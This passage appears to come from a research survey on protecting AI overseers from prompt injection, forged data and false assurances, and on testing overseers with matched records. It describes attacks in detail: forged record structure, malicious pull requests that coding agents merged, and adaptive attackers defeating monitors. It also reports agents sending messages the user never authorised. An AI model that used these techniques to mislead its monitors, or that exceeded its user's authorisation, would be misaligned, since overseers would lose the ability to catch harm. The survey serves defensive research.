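All the code in the tests was faulty, so the results do not show how many false alarms each defence would cause. The filter deletes any comment that the visible code can't confirm, including true ones, such as a note that another part of the program has already checked the input. A detector without that note might report a fault that isn't there. In Liu and Gao's tests, deepseek-chat did better when it saw which claims the code had refuted, so deletion may also discard useful clues.

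The detectors in this study were either small or built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might respond better to the instructions. But an operator who can remove unconfirmed claims has less reason to rely on a model to ignore them.

### Labelling text by its source

An operator who can't remove third-party text can label it with who wrote it and how it arrived. The overseer could then treat the supplier's email as a claim by an outsider. But Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tags, and an attacker may be able to forge the labels.

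*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of forgery. An email record contains details from the mail service, such as the sender's address, along with the sender's own text. The attacker writes text that imitates the structure of a record, and the model reads it as another email from someone the user trusts. Ordinary software follows exact rules about where each field begins and ends, so it would keep the planted text inside the original email, but a language model may accept a rough imitation.

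If *T* is the trusted part of the record, *U* is the outsider's part and *p* is the planted text, the attack works when

M(*T*, *U* + *p*) ≈ M(*T* + *p*, *U*).

The model treats the planted text as part of the trusted data. This happened in 31% to 43% of attempts across six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, when the records were in JSON, a common data format. For descriptions of web pages, the range was 33% to 100%.

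Choi and colleagues then tested an agent running GPT-5.2. Planted commands succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, but forged data succeeded in 49.1%. With forged data, the agent had no suspicious command to refuse and was still doing the user's task, but using false information.

One of the defences tested was an overseer called AlignmentCheck, which reads the whole record and judges whether each action fits the user's request. With it in place, the number of successful attacks fell only from 53 to 49 out of 108 (45.4%). AlignmentCheck asked for human review in 14 cases and gave the right reason in one. In the other 13, its explanation would have misdirected the reviewer.

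In another demonstration, Choi and colleagues asked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to review a pull request and merge it if the code was safe. The pull request's planted description imitated a record of the agent having already fetched the code. All three agents approved harmless code that existed only in the description and merged the real, malicious code. They asked the user for approval before merging, but the reasons they gave were based on the same false record.

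In a test of Claude's browser extension, a forged page element led the agent to click the wrong button. The extension asked the user for permission to click but didn't say which button, so the user lacked the information to catch the mistake. The browser can determine which button an action will press, so it could identify that button to a person or an AI overseer without relying on the agent's description.

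Labels are harder to forge if they contain an unpredictable code. Choi and colleagues added random codes to the names of the fields in JSON records, which cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less in the tests of models alone. It worked less well in the agent tests:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
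| Fixed rules on the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of each value's source | 0% | 36.5% |

Most of the attacks that got past the random codes added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction to be included in a total. The agent counted the item even though its code was wrong.

Strict tracking stopped every attack because software, rather than the model, recorded where each value came from. But the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. An overseer could instead use the same tracking only to decide which actions to send to a person. That might let the agent complete more tasks, but Choi and colleagues did not test it.

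### Extracting facts into fixed fields

Another way to limit third-party text is to let a separate model read it and pass on only the facts. For the invoice, this could work as follows:

1. An extraction model with no power to act reads the email and the invoice.
2. It fills in fixed fields for the supplier, the amount and the due date.
3. A program checks that each value has the right format.
4. The overseer receives the fields and the proposed payment, but never the email.

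The false assurance has no field, so it never reaches the overseer, but an attacker may still be able to change the values in the other fields. Choi and colleagues tested a version of this design for agents, and attacks using forged data still succeeded in 25.0% of attempts because planted text led the extraction model to return wrong values.

The steps above leave out the account number because planted text might get the extraction model to return the old number while the agent paid the new one, and everything would appear to match. Extraction is worth the risk only for facts that appear nowhere else, and a program can read the account number from the payment itself and compare it with the supplier list.

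The choice of fields also matters. A free-text field for the reason behind a change would let the false assurance reach the overseer again. Without a field for the sender's address, the overseer can't notice that the email came from an unfamiliar address. A fixed format also doesn't guarantee a good verdict, as the mixed results for structured prompts in log analysis showed.

### Reviewing short segments

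An overseer can also review a long record in short segments, with a fresh context for each. Planted text in one segment then can't affect the verdict on another, and a harmful action is easier to notice with less text around it. This approach has helped a small monitor find deliberate underperformance that it missed in whole transcripts, though those transcripts contained no planted text. It protects much less when the planted text and the harmful action are in the same segment.

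False alarms add up across segments. If each harmless segment has a probability *f* of causing one, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* segments is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per segment, a harmless record of 40 segments has about an 18% chance of causing an alarm. An operator who checks segments would need a much lower false-alarm rate than one who checks whole records, or more people to review the alarms.

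How the operator combines the results also matters. If a program takes the highest suspicion score, planted text in one segment can't lower the score of another. If a model reads all the segment reports and writes a summary, planted text that gets into one report can influence the whole summary.

Segments can also separate facts that are suspicious only together. Last month's invoice might be in one segment and the new bank account in another. The operator could include the supplier's account number from the company's own list with every segment. That would reveal that the new account doesn't match, but it wouldn't help with conflicts the operator hadn't anticipated.

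## How far do instructions, training and detectors protect an overseer?

Instructions, training and detectors stop most planted commands, but there is little evidence that they stop text that only frames, reassures or distracts. Developers usually count an attack as successful if the model carries out a planted instruction. This measure misses cases where an overseer ignores every such instruction but still reaches the wrong verdict because it believed a false statement.

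### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the overseer which text is only data and not to obey commands in that text. A method called spotlighting also marks all outside text so that the model can recognise it. Breitinger and colleagues report that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' tests. The developers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

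Those figures are for planted instructions. Warnings did little to protect Pandey and Bhujang's log summaries, or most of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's vulnerability detectors, from false statements.

A rule about one specific action may work better than a general warning. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave email agents 100 threads in which a colleague made two requests. The agent was authorized to do one, but the other meant writing to an outside contact without approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

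OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that a written policy on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful mistakes in workplace tasks from 18.8% to 8.0%. For the newer Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

Both experiments tested agents on confusing tasks, but nobody rewrote the text to get around the rule. An equivalent rule for an overseer would be to flag every payment to a new account, whatever the email says. This gives an attacker less opportunity to persuade the overseer, but it covers only the cases the operator thought of.

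### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, so that it follows instructions in outside text only when they agree with what the operator and user want. A stricter version trains the model to read outside text but never obey it. SecAlign, which takes the stricter approach, uses prompts that contain a planted command. Each prompt comes with two responses, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the command, and the model learns to prefer the first.

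The largest AI companies now train against automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built for this purpose after its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that uses about 1,800 attacks from public competitions. AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create it. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a figure of 1.0% for that model. Cheaper models, which may appeal to operators who need an overseer to check every action, are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better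 at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such a gain for Claude Haiku 5.5.

These attacks are fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports results for a Gray Swan attacker that learned on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. The last column adds probes, which are detectors that inspect tool outputs for planted instructions.

| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker, successful attempts | Adaptive attacker, with probes |
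|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since a real one would rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 attempts. The Fable 5.1 figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's safeguards redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from that model's answers. The attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5 did beat the models themselves, so a model can do very well on fixed attacks and still fail most of the time against an attacker who has practised.

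A similar caution applies to browser agents. The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and its headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem. In Anthropic's September tests, however, attacks succeeded against the model in 7 of 110 browser scenarios with the safeguards off, and in none with auto mode on.

All these figures count planted instructions that a model followed. They don't measure how often a model accepts false assurances, and a model that resists one may not resist the other. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, but that finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from tests with planted text.

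Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign on text without a command. They prepared 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the agent should never have replied. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. The SecAlign-trained version replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points, so the main problem was that both models did more than the user asked. SecAlign training made this problem worse.

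Their other result matters more for oversight, because an overseer needs to report attacks, while most agents only need to ignore them. They asked both models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, using 4,300 injections written by people. Neither model obeyed any, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version only 54.6%.

### Heads of Security

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, control attention directly. They leave the model's own weights unchanged and add a small set of trained gates to its attention heads. The software labels each token as trusted (the operator's and user's text and the model's own output), untrusted (usually tool outputs) or template (formatting). A head then computes its attention weights as

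weight on token *j* = γ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*) / [γ₁ exp(*s₁*) + … + γ*ₙ* exp(*sₙ*)],

where *s* is the usual score and γ is a gate between 0 and 1. Each head has its own gates, whose values depend on the labels of the token that is attending and the token it attends to. If every gate has the same value, they cancel out and the head works as before.

The table applies a gate of 0.1 to untrusted text in the earlier example of attention weights. The example has three tokens: the instruction and the evidence, which each score 2, and the attacker's planted text, which scores 3.

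| Text | No gate | Gate, with evidence from a trusted source | Gate, with evidence from an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Evidence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Planted text | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The gate protects the instruction in both cases. But when an outsider also wrote the evidence, as in a log or a pull request, the gate shrinks the evidence and the planted text by the same factor, so the planted text keeps its 2.7-fold advantage. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still read the evidence, but a gate can't give more weight to a true sentence than to a false one with the same label.

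Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on the same type of examples as SecAlign. For Llama 3.3 70B, this meant training 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. They tested this model and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. The first two rows below show the best result for RL-Hammer, an attacker model that learns by trial and error to reword injections.

| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
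|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer succeeds, GPT-OSS | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| RL-Hammer succeeds, Llama | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Fixed attacks succeed on AgentDojo, Llama | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Exam questions with worked examples, GPT-OSS | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Exam questions with worked examples, Llama | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack, Llama | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

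The gates give large gains against RL-Hammer and lower scores on exam questions only slightly. SecAlign's Llama did badly on those questions because it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. Performance fell much more on AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents, where Llama completed little more than half as many tasks with the gates as without them. Shilov and colleagues point out that strict separation does not suit tasks that require following outside instructions, such as those for installing software.

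The 10% and 1% figures may be too optimistic. RL-Hammer did worse when trained against the gated models than when trained against SecAlign, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with access to GPT-OSS's weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gated version, but needed about three times as much computing power as without the gates.

Learning a separate value for each of GPT-OSS's heads worked better than applying one value to all of them. With one value, the researchers could cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but the model then completed only 50.8% of its tasks. With learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the model completed 59.6% of its tasks.

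The gates also made GPT-OSS worse at reporting attacks. When it had to summarise emails and flag planted instructions, it flagged 11.03% of the instructions without the gates and 3.11% with them. Most of the learned gates reduce attention to outside text, but a minority increase it. With only that minority switched on, the model flagged 28.20% and obeyed planted instructions no more often than with all the gates on. An overseer may need the gates that increase attention more than the others, though nobody has tested them alone against a strong attacker.

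The security tests all used planted instructions, so the gates' effect on false assurances or distractors is unknown. An operator also needs access to the model's internals to install the gates.

### Detectors that read the text first

A detector screens outside text before the overseer reads it, then blocks the text, deletes the suspicious part or raises an alarm. Most detectors look for commands. *AgentWatcher* (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 examples and rewarded it for copying out the injected instruction. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction and flags any text that stops the model from following it. Breitinger and colleagues point out that such a detector does not flag text that contains only a false claim.

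Anthropic's probes are among the better recent detectors. They cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside these results.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on their paired emails. The first had an AUROC of 0.43 and the second 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. More training might teach a detector to recognise claims of authority, but the detector could not distinguish true claims from false ones, because their truth depends on what the user has authorised and the detector receives only the email. Flagging every such claim would also block honest approvals.

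Filters that look for instructions can also fail to protect judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one attack on judges succeeded 63.7% of the time despite such a filter. It explains that these filters recognise commands by typical markers, and that catching attacks made through content requires comparing the verdicts of several models.

*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete injections, in eight languages. The judges were two open models that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. In most of the languages, planted text made them accept more irrelevant passages, whether it was a command or just a copy of the query. PromptArmor removed commands in every language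 but usually left copied queries in place, because a passage that repeats the query doesn't look like an attack. When the researchers told the filter to look for copied queries, some reworded queries got through.

Natural-sounding but irrelevant text was the most effective against the filtered judges. It raised the share of irrelevant passages that one judge accepted from about a quarter, with nothing planted, to as much as 35%. The other judge's share rose little or not at all. Part of the increase may come from the filter itself, because it sometimes altered harmless passages and Vo and colleagues give no results for filtered clean passages.

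In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), translating commands from English made 74% of them less effective, though it strengthened some of the weaker ones. An operator still can't rely on a list of English phrases to detect attacks, since an attacker can try several languages.

### Counterfactual evaluation

An answer can mislead a judge without containing a command for a detector to find. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes superficial answers that win approval without any real reasoning. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch such answers by examining how the verdict behaves.

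One defence is for judges that have the true answer to a question and check a submission against it. In a blind attack, the attacker doesn't know the true answer and submits something meant to win approval whatever that answer is. To detect this, the judge marks the submission twice, once with the true answer and once with a false answer such as "Penguin".

| Verdict with the true answer | Verdict with a false answer | Conclusion |
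|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | The submission is correct |
| Correct | Correct | The submission is an attack |
| Incorrect | Either | The submission is wrong |

An honest correct answer passes only the first test, but a blind attack passes both because its success doesn't depend on the true answer.

The tested attack reworded the question and submitted it as the answer, without including any command. On 600 questions, OpenAI's o1 accepted 99.8% of these submissions under ordinary marking and GPT-4o accepted 95.8%. With the second test added, o1 classified 99.1% of all submissions correctly and GPT-4o 96.3%. GPT-4o still accepted 94.7% of correct answers, down from 97.8%. Weaker models did much worse, and Llama 3.1 8B classified only 40.0% of submissions correctly.

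These numbers make the method look better than it is. The judge's ordinary instructions were to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. In the second test, its instructions were explicitly to accept rephrased questions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can catch an attack its designers anticipated, but it is weak evidence about other attacks.

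The method also needs a known true answer, and many overseers have none. A code reviewer has no list of the faults in a new program. Payments are easier to test, because an operator could replace the supplier's account number on file with a random one and ask the overseer again. An overseer that approves the payment both times isn't using the number on file, perhaps because a false assurance has led it to ignore that number. The same result would occur if the supplier really had changed banks, so a person would have to check.

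An attacker who knows about the test could try to write text that works only when the answer on file looks plausible. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Can injection be eliminated?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on its context, including who sends it, who receives it and under what authority. An attacker can supply a false context in which a harmful action would be appropriate.

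The proof assumes that the agent can verify some claims but not others. It compares two situations that look identical to the agent after all its checks. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*. Its chance of error is *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the legitimate case, so

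*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

and at least one of the two chances is 50% or more. Better training can't change this, because the information the agent needs is missing.

The proof does not show that every system has such a pair of situations, but the experiments suggest that they are easy to create. An attacker model revised emails to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 until the agent sent a message without the user's permission. The revised emails worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, usually by forging an earlier message from the user, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The same revised emails worked on three other models 63% to 93% of the time.

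The argument is about actions, but it also applies to an overseer that only approves or blocks them, like the one that could not tell a legitimate change of bank account from a fraudulent one.

An overseer that writes reports can instead state that the account differs from the one on file and that only the email explains why, which is true in both cases. The proof doesn't rule out an overseer that always reports this. People still have to spend time checking, which an attacker can exploit by causing many such reports.

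The proof also doesn't cover many of the failures in code review and log analysis, because the overseer had the evidence but overlooked or discounted it. In Liu and Gao's study, deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked to check them. Better models and procedures could in principle eliminate such failures.

The best reply to the argument is that operators can change what the overseer sees. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof no longer applies when a trusted check, such as a signed message or a question to the user, makes the two situations distinguishable. They answer that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, and each check covers only some of them.

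Each point seems right for a different kind of overseer. An overseer that approves payments needs to verify only a few kinds of claim, and it can verify the most important one by calling the supplier on a known number. But an overseer that watches a general-purpose agent will encounter claims that nobody has prepared a check for. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

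## How can an overseer be tested for steered attention?

A defender can record an agent's actions once, then show the overseer that record several times with different third-party text in it. If the overseer's output reliably changes, the text must be responsible, because the actions are the same each time. Most agent benchmarks instead run the agent afresh under attack and measure whether it obeys a planted instruction.

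### One recording, three versions

The defender starts with a recording of the agent paying the fraudulent invoice, leaves every action unchanged, and prepares three versions of the email. One has no added text, one has neutral text such as delivery details, and one has planted text such as the false assurance. The neutral and planted text have the same length and position.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
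|---|---|
| One version, run twice | The overseer's ordinary inconsistency |
| No added text and neutral text | The effect of extra length |
| Neutral text and planted text | The effect of what the planted text says |
| No added text and planted text | The total effect of the attack |

The neutral version matters because length alone can change a verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a possible bias in which judges prefer the longer of two agent records even if the extra steps add nothing, and includes a test with padded records. The neutral text should also cover a subject similar to that of the planted text, since Lee and colleagues found that relevant-looking material distracts models more than random material.

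Swapping the email can make the record contradict itself. If the agent's reasoning quotes the original email, the overseer may flag the mismatch instead of the payment. The defender can avoid this by changing only text that the agent never mentions, or by removing the agent's reasoning from all three versions. Each run also needs a fresh context so that earlier runs don't affect it.

The nearest precedent is *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which varied the agent's own reasoning rather than third-party text. It first compared two browser agents, one of them instructed to sound confident and play down problems. The agents had nearly identical true success rates, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success by about 20 and 23 percentage points. Because the instructions could also have changed what the agent did, the researchers then rewrote only the reasoning in 800 recorded runs. When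 the rewritten reasoning included invented claims of progress, GPT-4o and another judge passed failed runs more often, by 20 to 30 percentage points. A judge's accuracy on the original records did not predict how well it would resist the rewritten ones, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor substitute for tests with altered records.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of harmful cases that the overseer flags |
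| Suppression | Share of harmful cases that it calls harmless |
| Omission | Share of reports on harmful cases that leave out or play down the harmful fact without calling the case harmless |
| Correct step | Share of harmful cases in which it names the step that did the harm |
| False alarms | Share of harmless cases that it flags |
| Time and cost | Seconds and tokens per case, including the slowest cases |
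| Human review | Chance that a person reviews the harmful item, given the staff's capacity |

The defender should count omissions separately from labeling errors, because planted text can ruin an overseer's summaries while leaving its labels mostly intact, as happened in the log experiments. Before running the test, the defender should write down the fact each report must include. For the invoice, that fact is that the new account differs from the one on file.

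Even with clear rules, omission is harder to score than a verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model classified each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, according to whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed full coverage. All eight classifications agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. In 43 of the other 69, the split was between failing to mention the gap and making a false claim.

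*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, keeps the judge's verdict separate from its written explanation and has people assess the explanations. A defender could do the same with a sample of the overseer's reports. If a model rather than a person scores them, it may read planted text that the overseer has quoted, and that text could steer the scorer too.

If a run ends at the token limit without a verdict, the defender should score it by what the real system would do next.

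### A worked example

Suppose the test has 400 harmful cases. The overseer flags 360 with neutral text and 340 with planted text, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 85%. The planted text could have changed more than 20 verdicts, since some cases may move in each direction:

| | Flagged with planted text | Missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with neutral text** | 330 | 30 |
| **Missed with neutral text** | 10 | 30 |

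The overseer lost 30 detections and gained 10. McNemar's test, introduced in 1947 for paired results like these, uses only the 40 cases that changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that cases with the same result both times give no information about which version produces more detections. Here, those are the 330 cases that the overseer flagged both times and the 30 it missed both times. If the planted text had no effect on the detection rate, losses and gains would be equally likely.

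With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|30 − 10| − 1)² / 40 = 361/40 ≈ 9.0.

The 1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A value of 9.0 gives a p-value of about 0.003, so a difference this large would be rare if the text had no effect. Treating the 90% and 85% as results from two separate sets of cases would give a p-value of about 0.04, much weaker evidence from the same data.

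Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version that treats each changed case as a coin toss, which here gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002. The choice rarely matters this far from the usual threshold of 0.05, but *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports one comparison where the approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. A defender should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. If the planted text is meant to cause false alarms, the defender should count changes in that direction, as Liu and Gao did.

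Suppose only 290 of the 340 detections name the right step. A score based on verdicts is still 85%, but the overseer directs a person to the actual harm in only 72.5% of cases. For the other 50 detections, the finance manager might investigate why the agent opened last month's invoice while the payment goes through.

The defender needs the same count for the neutral version to know whether the planted text caused these errors. If the overseer named the right step in 345 of its 360 detections there, the planted text reduced the number of correct reports by 55, while comparing verdicts alone would have shown a drop of 20.

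*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in monitors of coding agents. A filter with 847 rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections came within three steps of the start of the harm, about the same share as for alerts at random times.

When harm spans several steps, a defender can also measure the overlap between the flagged steps and the harmful steps, which is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If steps 6 and 7 are harmful and the overseer flags 7 and 8, the overlap is one-third.

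### Why one run is not enough

Some of the 40 changed verdicts would probably have changed anyway. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared the same 500 pairs of answers repeatedly at temperature zero, a setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. The outcome changed for 21.2% of the pairs, but the average score moved by only about one point between runs because the changes went both ways and mostly cancelled out.

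The rate of inconsistency varies with the setup, so a defender has to measure it for their own overseer. It was only 2% to 7% when GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without reasoning. In a small test in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed 6.4% of the time on average across ten identical runs.

Yorke's method subtracts the percentage of verdicts that change when the same input is rerun. Suppose that rerunning either version of the invoice test changes 20 of the 400 verdicts, or 5%. The planted text changed 10%, so the excess is five percentage points. Random changes are equally likely in either direction, so they do not invalidate McNemar's test, but they may have caused some of the 30 losses.

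*Gaming the Judge* reports the share of correct verdicts that flipped after the reasoning changed. In the worked example, the equivalent share is 30 out of 360, or 8.3%. This includes flips caused by ordinary inconsistency, so it should be reported alongside the flip rate from unchanged reruns.

Verdicts can also change more often without detection falling. If the overseer lost 30 detections and gained 30, McNemar's statistic would show no effect, even though the planted text might have steered dozens of verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for reworded prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks across 25 judges, even after allowing for each judge's disagreement with itself.

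Repeating each case and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge needed 11 runs on average for its majority verdict to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. Repeats do not add new cases, so 400 cases run 11 times still count as 400 in McNemar's test.

Getting the same verdict repeatedly doesn't show that it is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge's verdicts can be almost perfectly consistent while strongly favouring whichever answer comes first. An overseer that believes the same false assurance every time would also look very reliable.

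### Harmless actions with planted text

As in the code review tests, the defender needs harmless cases as well as harmful ones to catch an overseer that flags everything suspicious. In this test, both kinds of case should appear in all three versions. When planted text appears beside a legitimate payment, the overseer should report the text and approve the payment, so the test should count those two outputs separately.

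Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, shows that a test can easily confuse detecting an attack with predicting whether the agent will obey it. Sinha trained monitors to read the internal activity of a small agent and predict unsafe actions. One monitor, trained on unsafe runs against all other runs, perfectly separated clean runs from runs where the agent had resisted an attack (AUROC 1.000). It was much worse at predicting whether an attacked agent would obey (0.672). Training the same type of monitor only on attacked runs raised this score to 0.763, and another type reached 0.853. A simple classifier that read only the visible text did equally well.

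The test should include some harmless cases that look suspicious even without an attack. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 1,500 of these, such as a colleague's legitimate request to forward a document to the company's own audit address. A language model that checked the dataset's records and labels rejected 1,494 of them, often because they contained suspicious content. This is not a false-alarm rate for a working overseer, because the model was doing a different task, but it is a good reason not to let a model decide the test's correct answers unsupervised.

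*AgentDrift* also shows that generated test cases can contain clues to the right answer. In four of its five domains, particular names and companies appeared mostly in one category. A program that only looked up these details could tell attacked runs from the rest with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the more common answer. Fixed-action tests are less prone to this problem because the same names appear in every version of a case.

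### Changing one factor at a time

If planted text steers the overseer, the defender will want to know which feature of the text was responsible. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sort prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They developed the dimensions for attacks on agents, but most also apply to overseers.

| Dimension | The two categories | Bearing on an overseer |
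|---|---|---|
| Source label | Trusted or untrusted source | A false report from a trusted tool may be more persuasive than a stranger's claim |
| Fragmentation | One piece or several | Matters if the overseer reviews segments separately |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Affects whether a person can find the text |
| Instruction interpretability | Plain or needing decoding | Affects whether a person or filter can understand the text |
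| Conditionality | Always active or dependent on a condition | A test that never meets the condition will miss the attack |
| Agent state modification | One-off or stored for later | Matters if the overseer has a memory |
| Topic relation | On or off the task's topic | On-topic text is harder to dismiss as irrelevant |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions occur, or only their content | Steering usually changes the content of a verdict or report |
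| Original-task completion | Preserves or disrupts the task | A wrong verdict disrupts the task even if the report looks complete |

Of the nine dimensions, source label, topic relation and intended effect seem the most important for attention steering. The dimensions describe planted instructions, however, so a defender should add a tenth for whether the text gives a command or only makes a claim.

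Chang and colleagues also give examples of single-dimension controls, which are variants of one attack that each change one label and keep the others. For example, one variant splits the instruction between two places, and another makes it depend on a condition. To test an overseer, the defender could put the same false assurance in an email from an unknown sender and in the output of the company's own payment checker. If detection falls only in the second case, the source probably caused the drop.

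Changing only one label can still change other things about an attack. The control for intended effect, for example, replaces an attack that steals files with one that adds a sentence to the agent's reply. The new attack is also much less harmful, and a model might obey it for that reason.

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo and generated variants that changed several properties together, making the attacks conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks but failed on seven of the variants (17.5%). The variants sometimes had different tasks and success criteria, and Chang and colleagues warn that the increase in failures is not the causal effect of changing these properties. The result does show that a perfect score on an established benchmark can depend on which attacks the benchmark contains.

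### What existing benchmarks hold fixed

Chang and colleagues examined nine prompt injection benchmarks and found that most of the attacks were visible, plainly worded, unconditional and in one piece. Pairing categories from different dimensions, such as visibility and wording, gives 144 combinations, 19 of which appeared in none of the benchmarks. Most of the gaps were among the less common categories, where 15 of 36 combinations were missing.

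For attention steering, the more serious gap is in what the benchmarks vary.

| Resource | What varies | What stays fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, InjecAgent, WASP | The planted text and the agent's response | The user's task | Whether the agent carries out the attack |
| R-Judge, ATBench | The whole record | No matched text | Whether a monitor judges the record correctly |
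| *StepShield* | The agent's actions | The task, within each pair | When a monitor raises the alarm |
| *AgentDrift* | The whole record | No matched text | Whether a monitor finds the attack and the harmful steps |
| *Gaming the Judge* | The agent's reasoning | Actions and observations | Whether a judge changes its verdict |

None of these shows an overseer the same recorded actions with different third-party text. *StepShield* comes close to the reverse, varying the actions by pairing a harmful run with a clean run of the same task. The code review studies do keep the code the same, but they tested reviewers of submissions, not monitors of agents.

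Many benchmark tasks also barely require outside text. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agent can usually choose its next step from the user's prompt, without using what it finds in a file. A defence that ignores outside text can therefore score well, even though an overseer often needs that text to judge an action.

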